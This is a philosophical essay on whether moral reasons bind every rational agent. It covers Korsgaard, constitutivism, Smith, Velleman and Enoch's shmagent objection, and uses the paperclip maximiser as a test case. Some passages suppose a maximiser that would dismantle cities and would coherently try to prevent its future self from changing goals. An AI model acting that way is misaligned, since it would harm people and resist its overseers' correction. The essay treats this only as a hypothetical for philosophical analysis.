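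Korsgaard notes in a later essay, *The Activity of Reason*, that we call a person rational when her beliefs and actions conform to rational principles. That is the sense of "rational" meant here, and it doesn't require being clever. Nobody conforms to those principles all the time, so the requirement concerns what would move the woman when she does.

Korsgaard's requirement is the philosophical source of the restricted claim, which follows from it if we add *rationalism*, the view that moral requirements are requirements of reason:

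1. If a consideration gives an agent a reason to act, then being aware of it would motivate her insofar as she is rational. (Korsgaard's requirement)
2. A sound moral argument draws attention to a consideration that gives every agent a reason to act. (Rationalism)
3. A sound moral argument, once understood, would therefore motivate every agent insofar as she is rational. (The restricted claim, about being moved)

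If reasons must move anyone who is fully rational, then a person unmoved by a moral argument has no reason to do what it recommends or is not fully rational. Suppose a landlord is unmoved by an argument for keeping his tenant. A Humean who knows that he is perfectly rational can infer that he has no reason to keep her, and a Kantian who knows that he has such a reason can infer that he is not perfectly rational. His indifference alone supports neither conclusion.

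This gives critics a good answer to the grey man, who is just the kind of interruption Korsgaard described. The paperclip maximiser is harder to explain this way. We can say that fear stopped the woman from going to the dentist and that she would have gone without it, but the maximiser has no rage, grief or trapdoor to remove. If we repaired every fault we could find in its reasoning, it would presumably make paperclips more efficiently.

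Russell found a gap in the theory that bears on such cases. Korsgaard thought that something like grief can explain why someone *fails* to respond to a reason, but that a successful response needs no special explanation beyond the person's being rational. Russell compared this to a log catching fire. Dampness may explain why a log fails to burn, but we can also ask how a flame sets fire to a dry one, and "because it is flammable" is not much of an answer. He wanted to know how reason moves a body without the help of any desire.

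According to Russell, Korsgaard answered that every rational being's existing motives include the capacity to be moved by reason. If so, a machine without this capacity would not be rational in her sense, however well it planned. Yudkowsky had made a similar point about minds that know which acts are "fuzzle" but don't act on that knowledge.

*Reason and Practical Regret* contains a different objection, that Korsgaard's requirement is trivial because it rules out no theory of practical reason. Suppose someone holds that we all have a reason to count blades of grass. If we tell him that we have no motivation to do so, he can answer that we would if we were fully rational. The requirement can't refute him, and for the same reason it can't support people who think that we have a reason to be kind. This isn't a failing on Korsgaard's part, since she wanted to show only that doubts about whether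 reason can *move* us depend on doubts about what reason *requires*. But the Kantian derivations still have to show that morality is rational, and to do so without the circularity that Achmiz complained of.

### Does the maximiser know what is moral?

When someone in the 2013 discussion said that the paperclip maximiser knows what is moral and doesn't care, others questioned whether it does know. One asked how this differs from saying that a creationist knows what the speaker believes and doesn't care. We would say that the creationist is wrong about the age of the earth, so why not say that the maximiser is wrong about morality?

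A reply distinguished two mistakes that a paperclip maximiser might make about morality. It might be wrong about language, and think that the English word "moral" means "producing many paperclips". Or it might know that the word has to do with life and consciousness, but be wrong about paperclips and believe that they are good for these. The maximiser in the thought experiment makes neither mistake. Another participant concluded that it differs from us in its goals, and that there is "no general reason to assume that a difference in goals implies a factual disagreement". A creationist, by contrast, will make false predictions, for example about antibiotic resistance.

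This shows that the maximiser can know a great deal about morality, but not that it is convinced of it. Someone in the thread said that it "knows what is moral" in the sense that it can correctly predict humans. An anthropologist can know which foods a sect forbids, and predict whether it would forbid a newly discovered fruit, without believing that anyone ought to avoid these foods. Similarly, a maximiser that learns that a child is hiding in a barrel can conclude that people would call it wrong to use the barrel for target practice. If that is all it knows, its moral judgements are in inverted commas, and it is not Brink's amoralist.

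Whether the maximiser could know more than this depends on what "moral" means. One participant said it roughly means "that which one should do". He compared a definition that mentions life and consciousness to defining truth as "the earth is 5 billion years old, etc.", which lists things the word applies to instead of giving its meaning. On his definition, a maximiser that sincerely judged killing people immoral would be judging that it should not kill them, and we might doubt that it could go on killing with complete indifference. If it instead thought that it *should* make paperclips out of them, it would disagree with us and could be mistaken.

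The same discussion included a comparison with programming. Programmers can agree that a sort function is anything that puts a list in order while arguing over how best to write one. People may likewise agree that morality is what one should do but hold rival theories of what that is. If every theory counted as a new definition, people with different theories would be talking about different things and could never disagree about morality.

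### Yudkowsky's fixed standard

The defenders of "knows but doesn't care" relied on Yudkowsky's own account of "right", the subject of *The Meaning of Right*. He takes the word to name one fixed standard, concerned with things like life, happiness and freedom. A drug that made everybody enjoy cruelty would therefore make people stop caring about what is right, but it would not make cruelty right. Other minds can understand the standard and work out what it requires, but understanding it doesn't make them follow it.

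A participant illustrated this with the Pebblesorters, imaginary creatures from another of Yudkowsky's essays who care only about heaping pebbles in prime numbers. They could convince us that 15 is not prime, but we still wouldn't mind leaving 15 pebbles in a heap. Similarly, the maximiser might accept that dismantling a city is wrong but see no connection to paperclips. When somebody insisted that "moral" means what one should do, the answer was that the maximiser also knows what it should do, but cares instead about what it "clippyshould" do.

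Another participant explained this choice of vocabulary with an analogy. Suppose all humans had always spoken one language, called it "the Language", and then met aliens who communicate with quite different sounds. Whether the aliens have the Language depends on whether the word means the language we speak or any system of that kind. "Morality" could similarly mean our values or values in general, and on this reading Yudkowsky uses it for ours. Someone objected that "morality" cannot simply mean values in general, since some values are immoral or amoral. That seems right, but it leaves open what makes a set of values moral.

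Yudkowsky's account allows him to say, without qualification, that the maximiser should not dismantle the city. This is not advice about how the maximiser can get what it wants, and it still applies if the maximiser does not care. His "should" is therefore categorical in the way that Foot thought both morality and etiquette are. But her question about authority also arises here. The maximiser can agree with everything Yudkowsky says and reply that, by its own standard, it clippyshould go ahead. It has made no mistake, and we have given it no reason to stop. We have only told it that its plan fails a test that we care about and it does not. Critics who expect morality to have authority over every rational agent will say that this "should" lacks the authority that made it worth arguing about.

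Having two words also doesn't settle what to do. Elsewhere in the 2013 discussion, a participant who believed in objective morality challenged one who did not with a case about punishment. Albert thinks Charlie has committed a terrible sin and Brenda thinks he has done something trivial, but Charlie can't be both in jail and free. The sceptic replied that he would press for laws that agreed with his own morals. Yudkowsky, unlike the sceptic, thinks there is a correct answer about what is right, but he would have to deal with the maximiser in much the same way. If it accepts the answer and carries on, he has no further argument and will have to stop it by other means.

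Yudkowsky can reply that this was always our situation, since the all-compelling "should" he believed in when he was young does not exist. The reply works well against someone who wants a "should" that compels every mind. Korsgaard wants something more modest, a reason that an agent can ignore only by being less than fully rational, and the Pebblesorter example does not rule out such reasons. We have no reason to care about prime heaps, but she and Yudkowsky would disagree about whether the maximiser has a reason to care about people.

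## The Kantian attempt to derive moral requirements from agency

Kantians still have to show that reason requires morality, and they can't do it by writing morality into the definition of a rational agent. Their most ambitious attempt is *constitutivism*, which tries to derive moral requirements from what it is to be an agent.

Luca Ferrero explains constitutivism through a comparison with chess in the International Encyclopedia of Ethics (2020). A chess player has to move her rooks in straight lines, because if she moves one diagonally, she is no longer playing chess. She needs no further reason to follow the rule as long as she is playing. Similarly, if moral rules follow from the nature of agency, nobody can reject them and still be an agent.

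In *Constitutivism about Practical Reasons*, Katsafanas (2018) points out that a person who moves chess pieces legally but doesn't try to achieve checkmate, or at least a draw, isn't really playing chess. An aim is *constitutive* of an activity if everyone who engages in the activity has that aim, and having it is part of what makes it that activity. Katsafanas adds a principle called Success: if you aim at something, you have a reason to do what brings it about. A chess player therefore has a reason to take the queen whenever this brings checkmate closer. Katsafanas would say that a father who tries to lose to his young daughter is not a counterexample, because he is playing a more complicated version of chess in which a further aim overrules the usual one.

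A chess player who asks why she should try to take the queen has already committed herself to the answer by playing. A driver who asks why he should obey a speed limit has made no such commitment, so we have to mention fines, the danger to other people, or respect for the law, and he may not care about any of these.

Ferrero notes that chess differs from morality in two ways. The rules of chess are written in a rule book, but no definition of agency mentions lying or theft, so a constitutivist has to derive the rules against them. A chess player can also quit the game, just as Foot's club member can resign. Constitutivists usually reply that nobody can quit agency in this way, because deciding to quit would itself be something an agent does.

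### Kant's claim about rational beings

In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant claimed that the moral law holds for all rational beings, not only humans. His example in the preface is the command not to lie, which would also apply to any rational beings on other planets.

Kant didn't base morality on sympathy, or on anything else that a rational being might lack. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011), he thought that a requirement based on our feelings or interests would have authority over us only if we had them. He looked instead for a requirement that belongs to reason itself. This requirement, the *categorical imperative*, is to act only on principles that we could will as laws for every agent with rational capacities.

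Kant's claim would extend to a paperclip maximiser, provided it is a rational being in his sense, but Brink's explanation of why people usually care about doing right would not.

### Korsgaard's argument

The best-known modern version comes from Korsgaard, in *The Sources of Normativity*, a set of lectures she gave in 1992 and expanded into a book in 1996. Her argument is roughly this:

1. A self-conscious agent can step back from an impulse and ask whether it gives her a reason to act. While she is reflecting, she cannot act until she has an answer.
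2. To treat an impulse as a reason, she needs a principle that tells her which impulses to act on, and she has to adopt that principle herself.
3. The principle she adopts expresses her *practical identity*, a description under which she values herself and finds her life worth living.
4. She needs such an identity because she is a reflective being who can't act without reasons. If she is to value anything, she must value her own humanity, which means her nature as a being of this kind.
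5. Reasons are not private. If her humanity gives other people reasons, theirs gives her reasons, so she must value everyone's humanity.

If all five premises are true, every reflective agent has moral obligations to every other.

Korsgaard imagines a lawyer whose rich client has died and left his money to medical research. The lawyer finds a later will among the client's papers, which leaves everything to a worthless nephew who will spend it on beer and comic books. She could easily suppress it. The thought of doing so fills her with disapproval, but she can ask whether this feeling is really a reason. Perhaps she disapproves only because such acts usually do harm, and this one would do none. She is now inclined to do whatever is most useful, but she can also ask whether that inclination is a reason. A lower animal never has this problem because, as Korsgaard puts it, "its desires are its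 will".

Korsgaard argues that a reflective person who simply follows whichever desire she has at the moment has still adopted a principle, namely that the desire of the moment is a reason. This answers the objection that the lawyer could live this way without any principle, and answers it well, but it also shows how little the premise about principles requires. Korsgaard acknowledges this by distinguishing the categorical imperative from the *moral law*, which Kant had treated as the same thing. In her usage, the categorical imperative requires acting on some principle that one can will as a law, but leaves open what the law covers. The lawyer will live by her whims if it covers only the desire of the moment, and will be an egoist if it covers the interests of her whole life. The moral law covers every rational being, and requires her to act only on principles that all of them could agree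 to act on together.

Korsgaard says that whether a principle can serve as a law depends on how we think of our identities. She takes an example from Plato in which a man has borrowed a weapon whose owner has since gone mad and might hurt someone. According to Korsgaard, the man could will as a law the principle of refusing to return the weapon for that reason, but not the principle of refusing because he wants to keep it. A consistent egoist could will the second principle too, since his law covers only his own interests.

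### Immoral identities

Some identities come with obligations that hardly need stating. When we say that a psychiatrist doesn't betray her patients' confidences, everyone understands that she ought not to. People also say that they couldn't live with themselves if they did a certain thing, and Korsgaard takes this seriously. She argues that someone who violates the identity that matters most to them can no longer think of themselves in the way that made their life worth living, which is why the obligation feels unconditional.

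But people can value themselves under terrible descriptions. A knight who thinks of himself as a man of honour may feel bound to kill someone in a duel over an insult. A Mafioso may feel bound to kill for his family, and would despise himself if he went to the police. Both men have reflected, adopted a principle and lived up to it. Korsgaard concedes that her argument has so far left "an element of relativism".

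Korsgaard replies, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that a role binds us only if we can endorse it on reflection, and that the Mafioso can't justify what he does by universal principles. But the argument that he needs universal principles has to rest on her premises about humanity rather than on his practical identity, which commits him to putting the family first.

### From valuing something to valuing oneself

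Korsgaard approaches the value of humanity by asking why any particular identity matters. Suppose a man believes that people should think of themselves chiefly as members of their own communities. When he asks why his own ties matter so much, he relies on a claim about all human beings, that they need such ties and that life is meaningless without them. He now sees himself as an animal that needs to live in a community, and he has to think it matters whether such animals get what they need.

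The Mafioso can take the same step. Because he is a reflective being, he could not act without an identity, whether as a member of the family or as something else. If he decides that it doesn't matter whether such beings live up to their identities, he loses his reason to be loyal. If he decides that it does matter, he has placed a value on being human. In a later essay, *Valuing Our Humanity*, Korsgaard argues from what we pursue that when we treat things that are good for us as good absolutely, we express the value we necessarily place on ourselves.

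Several critics object that something can be a condition of value without being valuable itself. A smoker may find cigarettes worth having only because he is addicted, and still think his addiction is bad. Similarly, nothing would matter to us if we weren't reflective beings, but this doesn't by itself show that reflective beings matter.

Korsgaard answers that some principles are part of the activity of reasoning, so they need nothing further to give them authority. The smoker can disown his addiction because he has other reasons to appeal to, such as his health, but he can't disown his whole capacity for having reasons and still act for reasons.

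The Kantian argument shows that an agent has to rely on her capacity for judgement, but not that she has to value it for its own sake. A monk might believe that only God matters. He uses his judgement to decide how to serve God, and he looks after his mind because he needs it for prayer. He may be wrong about his own worth, but he doesn't seem to contradict himself by acting on his judgement.

Sharon Street, whose view Katsafanas also describes, accepts the Kantian claim that we can't value something while fully believing that there is no reason to value it. But she thinks we find that reason among our other values, and she denies that the search for reasons must end with the value of humanity. In her view, the most we can ask of people is that their values cohere with one another.

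If Street is right, a thoroughly coherent villain is possible. In *Morality as consistency in living*, a discussion of Korsgaard's lectures, Gibbard (1999) raised the case of a consistent Caligula, an emperor who aims at other people's suffering. We can add that he reflects calmly, gives up any pleasure that would interfere with his cruelty, and has no regrets. He values other people's pain because it displays his power, and he values his power because he knows of nothing more glorious than an emperor whom everyone fears. His justification is circular, but on Street's view ours is too, though the circle is larger.

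Because Korsgaard can't say that such a man contradicts himself about cruelty, she has to argue that he values himself as the source of his ends when he pursues them, and that he can't then treat his victims as if they had no such value.

### From my reasons to yours

Caligula can admit that his victims value themselves just as he values himself. That gives them a reason to run away, but it doesn't give him a reason to let them go. Korsgaard accepts this point. Thomas Nagel and Alan Gewirth had both argued from the value I place on my own ends to the value of yours, and she notes that critics always object that consistency can force me to admit your desires are reasons for you, but not that they are reasons for me. She adds that even if consistency could do this, the resulting obligation would be of the wrong kind, because Caligula would owe it to himself, rather than to his victims, to spare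 them.

Korsgaard therefore tries to show that reasons were never private in the first place. She models her argument on Ludwig Wittgenstein's argument against a private language. Suppose you write "S" in your diary whenever you have a certain sensation, which you can't describe in any other way, even as an itch or a tickle. You could never misuse "S", because whatever struck you as S would be S. But a word has meaning only if there is a rule for using it that someone could break, and I could teach you any rule I can hold myself to. She argues that reasons depend on rules in the same way. Calling something a reason lays down a rule that one should act on it, and if I can bind myself by that rule, I must be able to bind you by it too.

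She thinks we can see this in daily life. If I call your name in the street, you can walk on, but you will then be ignoring me, and you will probably call back that you are late for an appointment. If a student asks to see a teacher and they settle on three o'clock tomorrow, they seem to have made one decision together. It would be inaccurate to say that each consulted private reasons and announced the result.

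Her most important example, taken from Nagel, is of someone tormenting a stranger. The stranger asks, "How would you like it if someone did that to you?" The tormentor realises that he would not only dislike it but resent it, because he would think the other person had a reason to stop. He would think that his being a person was enough to give them that reason, and the stranger is a person too.

An egoist will reply that humans are very sensitive to pressure from each other, but that this is a fact about our psychology, not our reasons. Korsgaard answers that we can't hear words in our own language as mere noise. If the tormentor hears the question as a question, he has already acknowledged that someone is asking it.

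The fact that reasons are public doesn't seem to be enough to show that people must share them. Two chess players understand each other's reasons. White knows that Black has a reason to take her queen, could explain it to a bystander, and would be mistaken if she thought it was a reason to move a pawn. The reason is as public as the meaning of a word, but White has no reason to help Black take the queen. Korsgaard may say that the players also share some reasons, such as a reason to keep to the rules, and that even rivals have to reason together to arrange a game. That is true, and it suggests that people often share reasons, but Caligula's defence requires only that he doesn't have to. He can understand that someone is screaming, and even enjoy it partly because he understands it, without sharing that person's reasons.

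Korsgaard considers a person who resists the argument by saying that being tortured would be terrible in his own case because he is himself. She writes that the argument never really fails in this way. She may be right about nearly everyone who has ever lived, since few people are as single-minded as our Caligula, but that isn't enough to support a claim about every rational being.

### What Self-Constitution changes

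According to Katsafanas, Korsgaard holds in *Self-Constitution* (2009) that a movement is an action only if we can attribute it to the agent as a whole, and not just to some impulse inside her. A woman who wants both to go for a walk and to carry on working needs a principle for choosing between the two, and some principles unify her better than others. Korsgaard argues that only the categorical imperative unifies an agent fully, so it governs everything that counts as an action. A chess player can get up and leave the game, but Korsgaard says that acting is our "plight", and that a principle belonging to an activity we can't escape binds us unconditionally.

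An obvious worry is that a murder wouldn't count as an action, because it violates the categorical imperative, and so nobody could be blamed for it. Ferrero gives the usual reply that an action has to be subject to the standard but doesn't have to meet it. A house with a leaking roof is still a house, but it is a bad one because keeping out the rain is part of what houses are for.

In the later book, Korsgaard still needs a step from my reasons to yours. In Ferrero's summary, she gets from unity to morality by claiming that genuine reasons must be acceptable to all rational agents. Without that claim, Caligula seems more unified than most decent people, because every part of him serves a single project.

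### The paperclip maximiser and Korsgaard's premises

The simplest maximiser, nshepperd's program from the 2013 discussion, already fails the premise about reflection. It may notice that a sensor is faulty and stop relying on it, but nothing in its design makes it consider whether the number of paperclips is a reason to do anything. Its desire is its will, as Korsgaard says of lower animals, even though it has technical knowledge. Her argument therefore does not apply to it, and it is not irrational in her sense when it dismantles a city.

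A paperclip maximiser can be good at science without questioning its goal. It can ask what to believe purely for the sake of paperclips, since accurate beliefs about iron ore help it to make them. Korsgaard's discussion of alien scientists might suggest instead that anything so good at science must be reflective. She argues that the aliens would share our most general concepts of the right and the good, because they must have asked themselves what they ought to believe, and so must face normative questions like ours. But she infers from this that the aliens are social as well as rational, and the maximiser may not be social.

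Suppose we build a maximiser that does ask whether to act on its urge to make paperclips, and so satisfies the premise about reflection. It adopts the principle of doing whatever leads to the most paperclips, and would gladly have every other agent follow that principle. It thinks of itself as the guardian of paperclips and finds its existence worthwhile under that description. Korsgaard has no objection yet, because an egoist or a Mafioso could meet these conditions too.

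The first premise that the reflective maximiser can reject is the one about its own humanity or, in its case, its rational nature. Korsgaard wants it to accept that paperclips matter because they matter to it, and to conclude that it must matter too. It can accept the first claim and refuse the conclusion, as the monk did. It protects its processors only because they help it make paperclips, and it would melt them down for a final box if it ran out of other metal. Korsgaard would say that it can't act without endorsing its nature as a being that acts for reasons. It can reply that it endorses this nature only as a means of making paperclips, as it would a good furnace.

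The question about the tormentor has little effect on the paperclip-making machine either. If we ask how it would like it if someone took it apart, its answer will depend on what they would do with the pieces. It would object if we meant to build a hospital, but it would not object or feel any resentment if another machine could turn the pieces into more paperclips than it would ever have made itself.

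Korsgaard might say that she never meant her argument to cover such a machine. She calls it a fact about human nature that we obligate ourselves, and she often writes "human" where Kant would have written "rational". *Agency as Normative Kind* (2025) argues that constitutivism in general collapses into Aristotelianism. Ferrero describes one Aristotelian version that starts from our nature as human beings instead of from rational agency as such. Such a theory might explain what is wrong with Caligula, who is a failure as a human being however consistent he is. But it gives up Kant's claim about all rational beings, and it doesn't apply to a machine.

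A constitutivist who wants to include the maximiser can start from a less demanding idea of agency, but moral requirements are then harder to derive. Katsafanas illustrates this difficulty with driving. If we define driving as operating a vehicle while obeying the traffic laws, we can easily prove that all drivers have a reason to stop at red lights, but only because we put the laws into the definition. It is much more plausible to define driving simply as operating a vehicle, but it is hard to see how anything about red lights could follow from that definition.

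### Smith's ideal agent

Michael Smith tries to derive morality from a thin idea of agency. In *A constitutivist theory of reasons*, Smith (2013) describes the "holy grail of moral philosophy" as an argument that anyone who can respond rationally to her situation, and does so, would choose to do what is moral. This is close to the restricted claim that moral arguments must persuade all rational agents, if persuading them means moving them to act. His earlier book *The Moral Problem* (1994) relied on the idea that fully rational people's desires would converge. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) says that the book's answer was wrong and that a more promising one lies in the nature of agency.

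Some kinds of thing have a standard by which their members are good or bad. A toaster that burns the bread is a bad toaster, and a burglar who keeps getting caught is a bad burglar, but pebbles have no such standard. Smith thinks agents have one too. An agent uses her beliefs about the world to get what she desires for its own sake, so a good agent is good at knowing the world and at realising her desires in it. An *ideal* agent does both as well as possible. According to Smith, something is good relative to you if your ideal counterpart would want it for its own sake, and you have reason to want whatever is good in this sense.

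The paperclip maximiser clearly counts as an agent on this account, but so far the account gives it no reason to change its goal. Hume put no limits on what an ideal agent might desire for its own sake. If he was right, the ideal counterpart of a man who tortures babies for fun would be better at torturing them, and the ideal paperclip maximiser would make more paperclips.

Smith thinks that Hume's picture contains a conflict. Suppose a man wants, for its own sake, to believe that his wife is faithful. His ideal counterpart is perfect at realising his desires, so he believes this whether or not it is true. But the counterpart is also perfect at knowing the world, so he believes it only if it is true, and he can't do both. Smith's solution is to give every ideal agent a further desire not to interfere with his own capacity for knowledge. This desire overrides any wish to believe something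 regardless of the facts. It would make the man's mind more coherent and therefore closer to the ideal.

Smith then extends the desire to the agent's own future. A woman who arranges to deceive herself next year is no better as an agent than one who deceives herself today, so an ideal agent also protects her later capacity for knowledge. She protects her later capacity to realise her desires too, and doesn't arrange to thwart her future self in case she changes her mind. Smith argues that it would be arbitrary to stop at herself, because she directly controls only her present beliefs and desires, not her later ones or other people's. He concludes that every ideal agent wants to help anyone who depends on her to have these two capacities, and not to interfere when they use them.

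If this is right, many ordinary moral rules follow. A young man who promises to meet a friend at the cinema and stays at home because he doesn't feel like going has given her a false belief and deprived her of the chance to do something else she wanted. A father who teaches his daughter that books are useless, and that a girl can get ahead only by attaching herself to a powerful man, damages her ability to learn about the world and to get what she wants from it.

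One might object that the conflict arises only for people who want to believe things regardless of the truth. The maximiser, which wants paperclips, has no such desire. Smith can reply that an ideal agent's capacities must be robust, so that she would use them well even if her desires were very different, just as an ideal bridge must be able to withstand a high wind even if one never comes.

Michael Bukowski argues that Smith assumes both this demand for robustness and the step to other people without defending them. He also argues that even if an ideal agent must have certain desires, Smith can't establish that we have reason to share them. *Functional Constitutivism's Misunderstood Resources* replies that Smith can answer these objections, though its subtitle calls this a limited defence. Enoch objected to constitutivism by imagining beings that are almost but not quite agents, and later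 examined Smith's view critically in *Constitutivism*.

Bukowski seems right to doubt the step from an agent's own capacities to other people's. A toaster can fail to help other toasters without being defective. Smith's own example of a good tennis player reliably wins, which she can do only by frustrating her opponents' desire to win. Smith could answer that agency is special because an ideal agent already has to protect capacities she doesn't directly control, namely her own later ones.

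But the maximiser protects its later self, and not the inhabitants of a city, simply because its later self will make paperclips. Smith would have to say that an ideal maximiser protects its later capacities even if it will use them for something else, and so wants to help a future self that has lost interest in paperclips and makes staples instead. Someone who thinks a maximiser can coherently try to prevent this change will not accept the first extension of Smith's argument, and so has no reason to accept the extension to other people.

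### Velleman's more modest version

J. David Velleman claims less for constitutivism. As Katsafanas reconstructs his argument, it begins with the fact that we usually know what we are doing without observing ourselves. You don't have to look at your feet to know that you are walking to your office. Velleman explains this by arguing that we have a standing desire to know what we are doing, which we satisfy by forming expectations about our behaviour and then fulfilling them.

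Suppose you want a cup of coffee. You would understand what you were doing if you poured one, but not if you emptied the pot into the sink, so your desire to understand yourself inclines you to pour the cup. Velleman thinks this desire helps cause every action, and that a movement without it would not be an action. If he is right, self-understanding is a constitutive aim of action, as checkmate is of chess, and by the Success principle everyone has a reason to do what makes sense to them.

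This gives some support to honesty. A man who tells each of his three fiancées a different story may find it hard to make sense of his own life. But other villains, including our Caligula, understand themselves very well. Velleman accepts this and claims only that the resulting norms "favor morality without requiring or guaranteeing it".

Velleman's version can't establish the restricted claim that moral arguments must persuade every rational agent, and he doesn't intend it to. If the paperclip maximiser has no desire to understand itself, it doesn't act in Velleman's sense, even when it builds factories. If we give it that desire, the maximiser will satisfy it more easily than most people do, because everything it does makes sense as a way of making paperclips.

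## Whether a mind could lack the kind of agency that binds it

A machine that isn't an agent by Velleman's definition has no obvious reason to care that it isn't one. In *Agency, shmagency*, David Enoch (2006) used this kind of indifference to object to every form of constitutivism. Even if agency has a built-in aim from which norms follow, he asked, why should anyone care about being an agent?

### Enoch's shmagent

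His argument runs roughly like this:

1. Agency has a built-in aim, such as constituting oneself (Korsgaard) or understanding oneself (Velleman). Nothing that lacks the aim is an agent.
2. The aim sets standards for acting well, as the aim of checkmate sets standards for playing chess well.
3. The standards of an activity give someone reasons only if she has a reason to take part in the activity.
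4. Agency is like other activities in this respect.
5. The standards of agency therefore give someone reasons only if she has a reason to be an agent.
6. Those standards can't supply that reason, because they have no force until she has it.
7. Constitutivism therefore can't explain where all our reasons come from.

Enoch grants the claims about the aim and its standards for the sake of argument, so his objection would stand even if Korsgaard's derivation had no gaps. He supports the claim about taking part by comparing agency with games. In *The Shmagency Question*, Silverstein (2015) gives the example of a chess game in a building about to collapse. Advancing the rook may be the correct chess move, but the player should leave.

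Katsafanas's Success principle, that aiming at something gives you a reason to do what brings it about, conflicts with this part of the argument. Someone who accepts it will say that the player does have a reason to advance her rook, though a weak one compared with her reason to leave. This is harder to say about an example in Paakkunainen's *Doing Away with the “Shmagency” Objection to Constitutivism* (2018). A man invents a game of stealing food from children, with rules that determine who plays it well, and then finds that he can't stop playing. Taking a lunch box unnoticed would be an excellent move, but he doesn't seem to have even a weak reason to make it.

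To show that agency might be optional too, Enoch imagines a *shmagent*, "a nonagent who is very similar to agents" but lacks the aim built into agency. The shmagent performs "shmactions", which look much like actions but aren't. If Korsgaard tells him that he can't act without trying to constitute himself, he replies that he is happy not acting. Similarly, someone told that his bishop has moved illegally could reply that he is only pushing the pieces around for fun, not playing chess.

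The shmagent doesn't have to reject morality. He may agree that he has a reason to keep his promises and deny only that the reason comes from the nature of agency. Enoch also doesn't say that nobody has a reason to be an agent. If there is such a reason, constitutivists can't derive it from agency, and if they derive it from something else, they give up the claim that agency is the source of all our reasons.

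Suppose a constitutivist concedes that agency is optional and instead derives our reasons from "uberagency", a more inclusive activity that both agents and shmagents engage in. Ferrero (2009), in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*, points out that Enoch could then imagine somebody who doesn't care about uberagency, and so on without end. The constitutivist has to find an activity that isn't optional, and Ferrero thinks agency already is one.

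### The reply that agency is inescapable

Ferrero uses "agency" to mean the capacity to guide one's actions by reasons, and to ask for and give reasons. He thinks it differs from activities like chess in two ways. It covers more, since anyone who plays chess, runs a shop or joins a choir is also exercising agency, and so is someone who has quit one of these and is deciding what to do next. It is also closed under reflection, meaning that nobody can stop being an agent while considering whether to be one, because weighing reasons is part of what agents do. A chess player, by contrast, can stop playing while she considers whether chess is worth her time.

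If the shmagent really wants a reason to become an agent, he is taking part in the practice he claims not to care about. If he is as indifferent as he claims, the sounds he makes aren't a request for anything. Ferrero compares him to a parrot taught to recite the shmagent's speech. Ferrero doesn't deny that completely indifferent beings can exist, but he thinks they threaten constitutivism no more than the parrot does.

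In a passage that Silverstein quotes, Velleman asks whether the shmagent is making an autonomous choice between agency and shmagency or "an autonomish shmoice". If it is a choice, he is already an agent, and if it is a shmoice, nobody knows what would count as a good answer. Korsgaard makes a related point about people who try to avoid acting altogether, since in her view choosing not to act "makes not acting a kind of action".

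An agent can end her own agency, for a night with a sleeping pill or permanently by suicide. Ferrero accepts this, but a woman who wonders whether to take a sleeping pill is weighing reasons, and if she decides to take one, she still has to find the bottle and swallow the pill. She follows the standards of agency until she falls asleep.

Enoch had anticipated part of this reply, suggesting that someone who can't leave the game of agency might still play it "half-heartedly, indeed under protest", without accepting its aim as his own. Ferrero answers with the example of a chess player who has a gun to her head. She may make legal and even good moves until the end of the game, but she is really trying to avoid being shot, not to win. She is still acting on an aim of her own, as is anyone who pretends. Because pretending is something one does on purpose, people can pretend to play chess without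 playing it, but they can't pretend to be agents without being agents.

This argument seems to support a narrower conclusion than Ferrero draws from it. It shows that the shmagent can't debate what to do while remaining wholly outside agency. But a chess player isn't bound by the standards of chess just because she can't leave the board.

### Why being stuck with an aim may not be enough

In *Shmagency Revisited* (2010), Enoch argued that the norms built into agency may be as arbitrary as the desires we happen to have. He describes a reluctant patriot who thinks patriotism is unjustified and has tried to stop caring, but is still moved by the flag and the national anthem. If we tell the patriot that he cares how his country's tennis team does, we are right, but we haven't told him whether he *should* care.

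Enoch also denied that his objection needs a shmagent who can defend it. As Paakkunainen explains, he drew a comparison with a philosopher who writes a paper arguing that nobody should write philosophy papers. It is odd of her to make the argument in a paper, but if it is sound, other people shouldn't write philosophy papers, whether or not she is a hypocrite. Similarly, if the standards of agency need outside support, constitutivists have a problem even if no shmagent can intelligibly raise it.

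Ferrero concedes that his reply disarms the sceptic without refuting him. The reply is one of a family of arguments that start from what we must accept to think or act at all. The philosopher Barry Stroud objected in 1968 that such arguments can show what we have to believe but not that it is true. Ferrero answers that showing nobody could reach the sceptic's conclusion while reasoning correctly would still be a strong result. He allows that beings with radically different minds might seriously entertain doubts that we can't. But he is writing there about doubts concerning knowledge, and he isn't sure the point carries over to reasons for action.

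A further problem is that people may be able to escape the kind of agency that has moral content. Take a woman who deliberates about whether to change jobs but has no interest in unifying herself. She guides what she does by reasons, so she is an agent in Ferrero's broad sense, but she lacks the aim that Korsgaard builds into agency. Ferrero would say that a shmagent like her is only proposing a different account of agency, and he leaves it to others to decide which account is correct. But he also admits that agency in the broad sense may be too thin to yield any particular norms. The agency that nobody who deliberates can escape may therefore have no moral content.

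Katsafanas tries to close this gap with a weaker claim. In *Agency and the Foundations of Ethics* (2013), he writes that the authority of universal norms "arises from a certain form of inescapability", but he doesn't claim that Kant's moral law is built into action. One of the two aims he finds in action is Nietzsche's will to power, roughly the aim of meeting and overcoming resistance. By the Success principle, everyone who acts then has some reason to take on difficult things. A climber would have a reason to prefer the harder route, and a general would have a reason to prefer the better-defended city, so this aim can't replace a prohibition on conquest.

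The grudging patriot is a difficulty for Katsafanas too, because we don't usually think that a compulsion gives us a good reason to do what it drives us to do. His answer is that we can't help *approving* of the will to power, whereas the patriot disapproves of his patriotism. But if the patriot's schooling had been more thorough, he might be unable to help approving either. He would be less troubled, but he wouldn't have a better reason to care about the tennis. Katsafanas can reply that other people can criticise the patriot from outside his patriotism, while nobody who acts is free of the will to power. But that is true only of beings who share the aim of seeking resistance to overcome. A machine that wants steel presumably doesn't share it, because it would rather get the steel without resistance.

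### Asking from inside and from outside

Silverstein defends constitutivism but thinks its defenders shouldn't have relied on the claim that agency is inescapable. We escape agency every night when we fall asleep. We can't leave it *on purpose* without acting, but a man also can't leave his office without first doing something in it, such as standing up, and he isn't trapped there. He can still ask whether he should stay. Silverstein adds that when we really have no alternative, questions about what we should do usually lose their point. For example, someone falling from a great height has no use for advice about whether to fall.

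He therefore separates two questions that sound the same. An agent who asks "Should I be an agent?" is asking while exercising agency. People often ask versions of this question, such as whether to take a nap, whether to have a general or local anaesthetic, or whether to throw themselves on a grenade to save their friends. The answer may well be to give up one's agency, temporarily or permanently.

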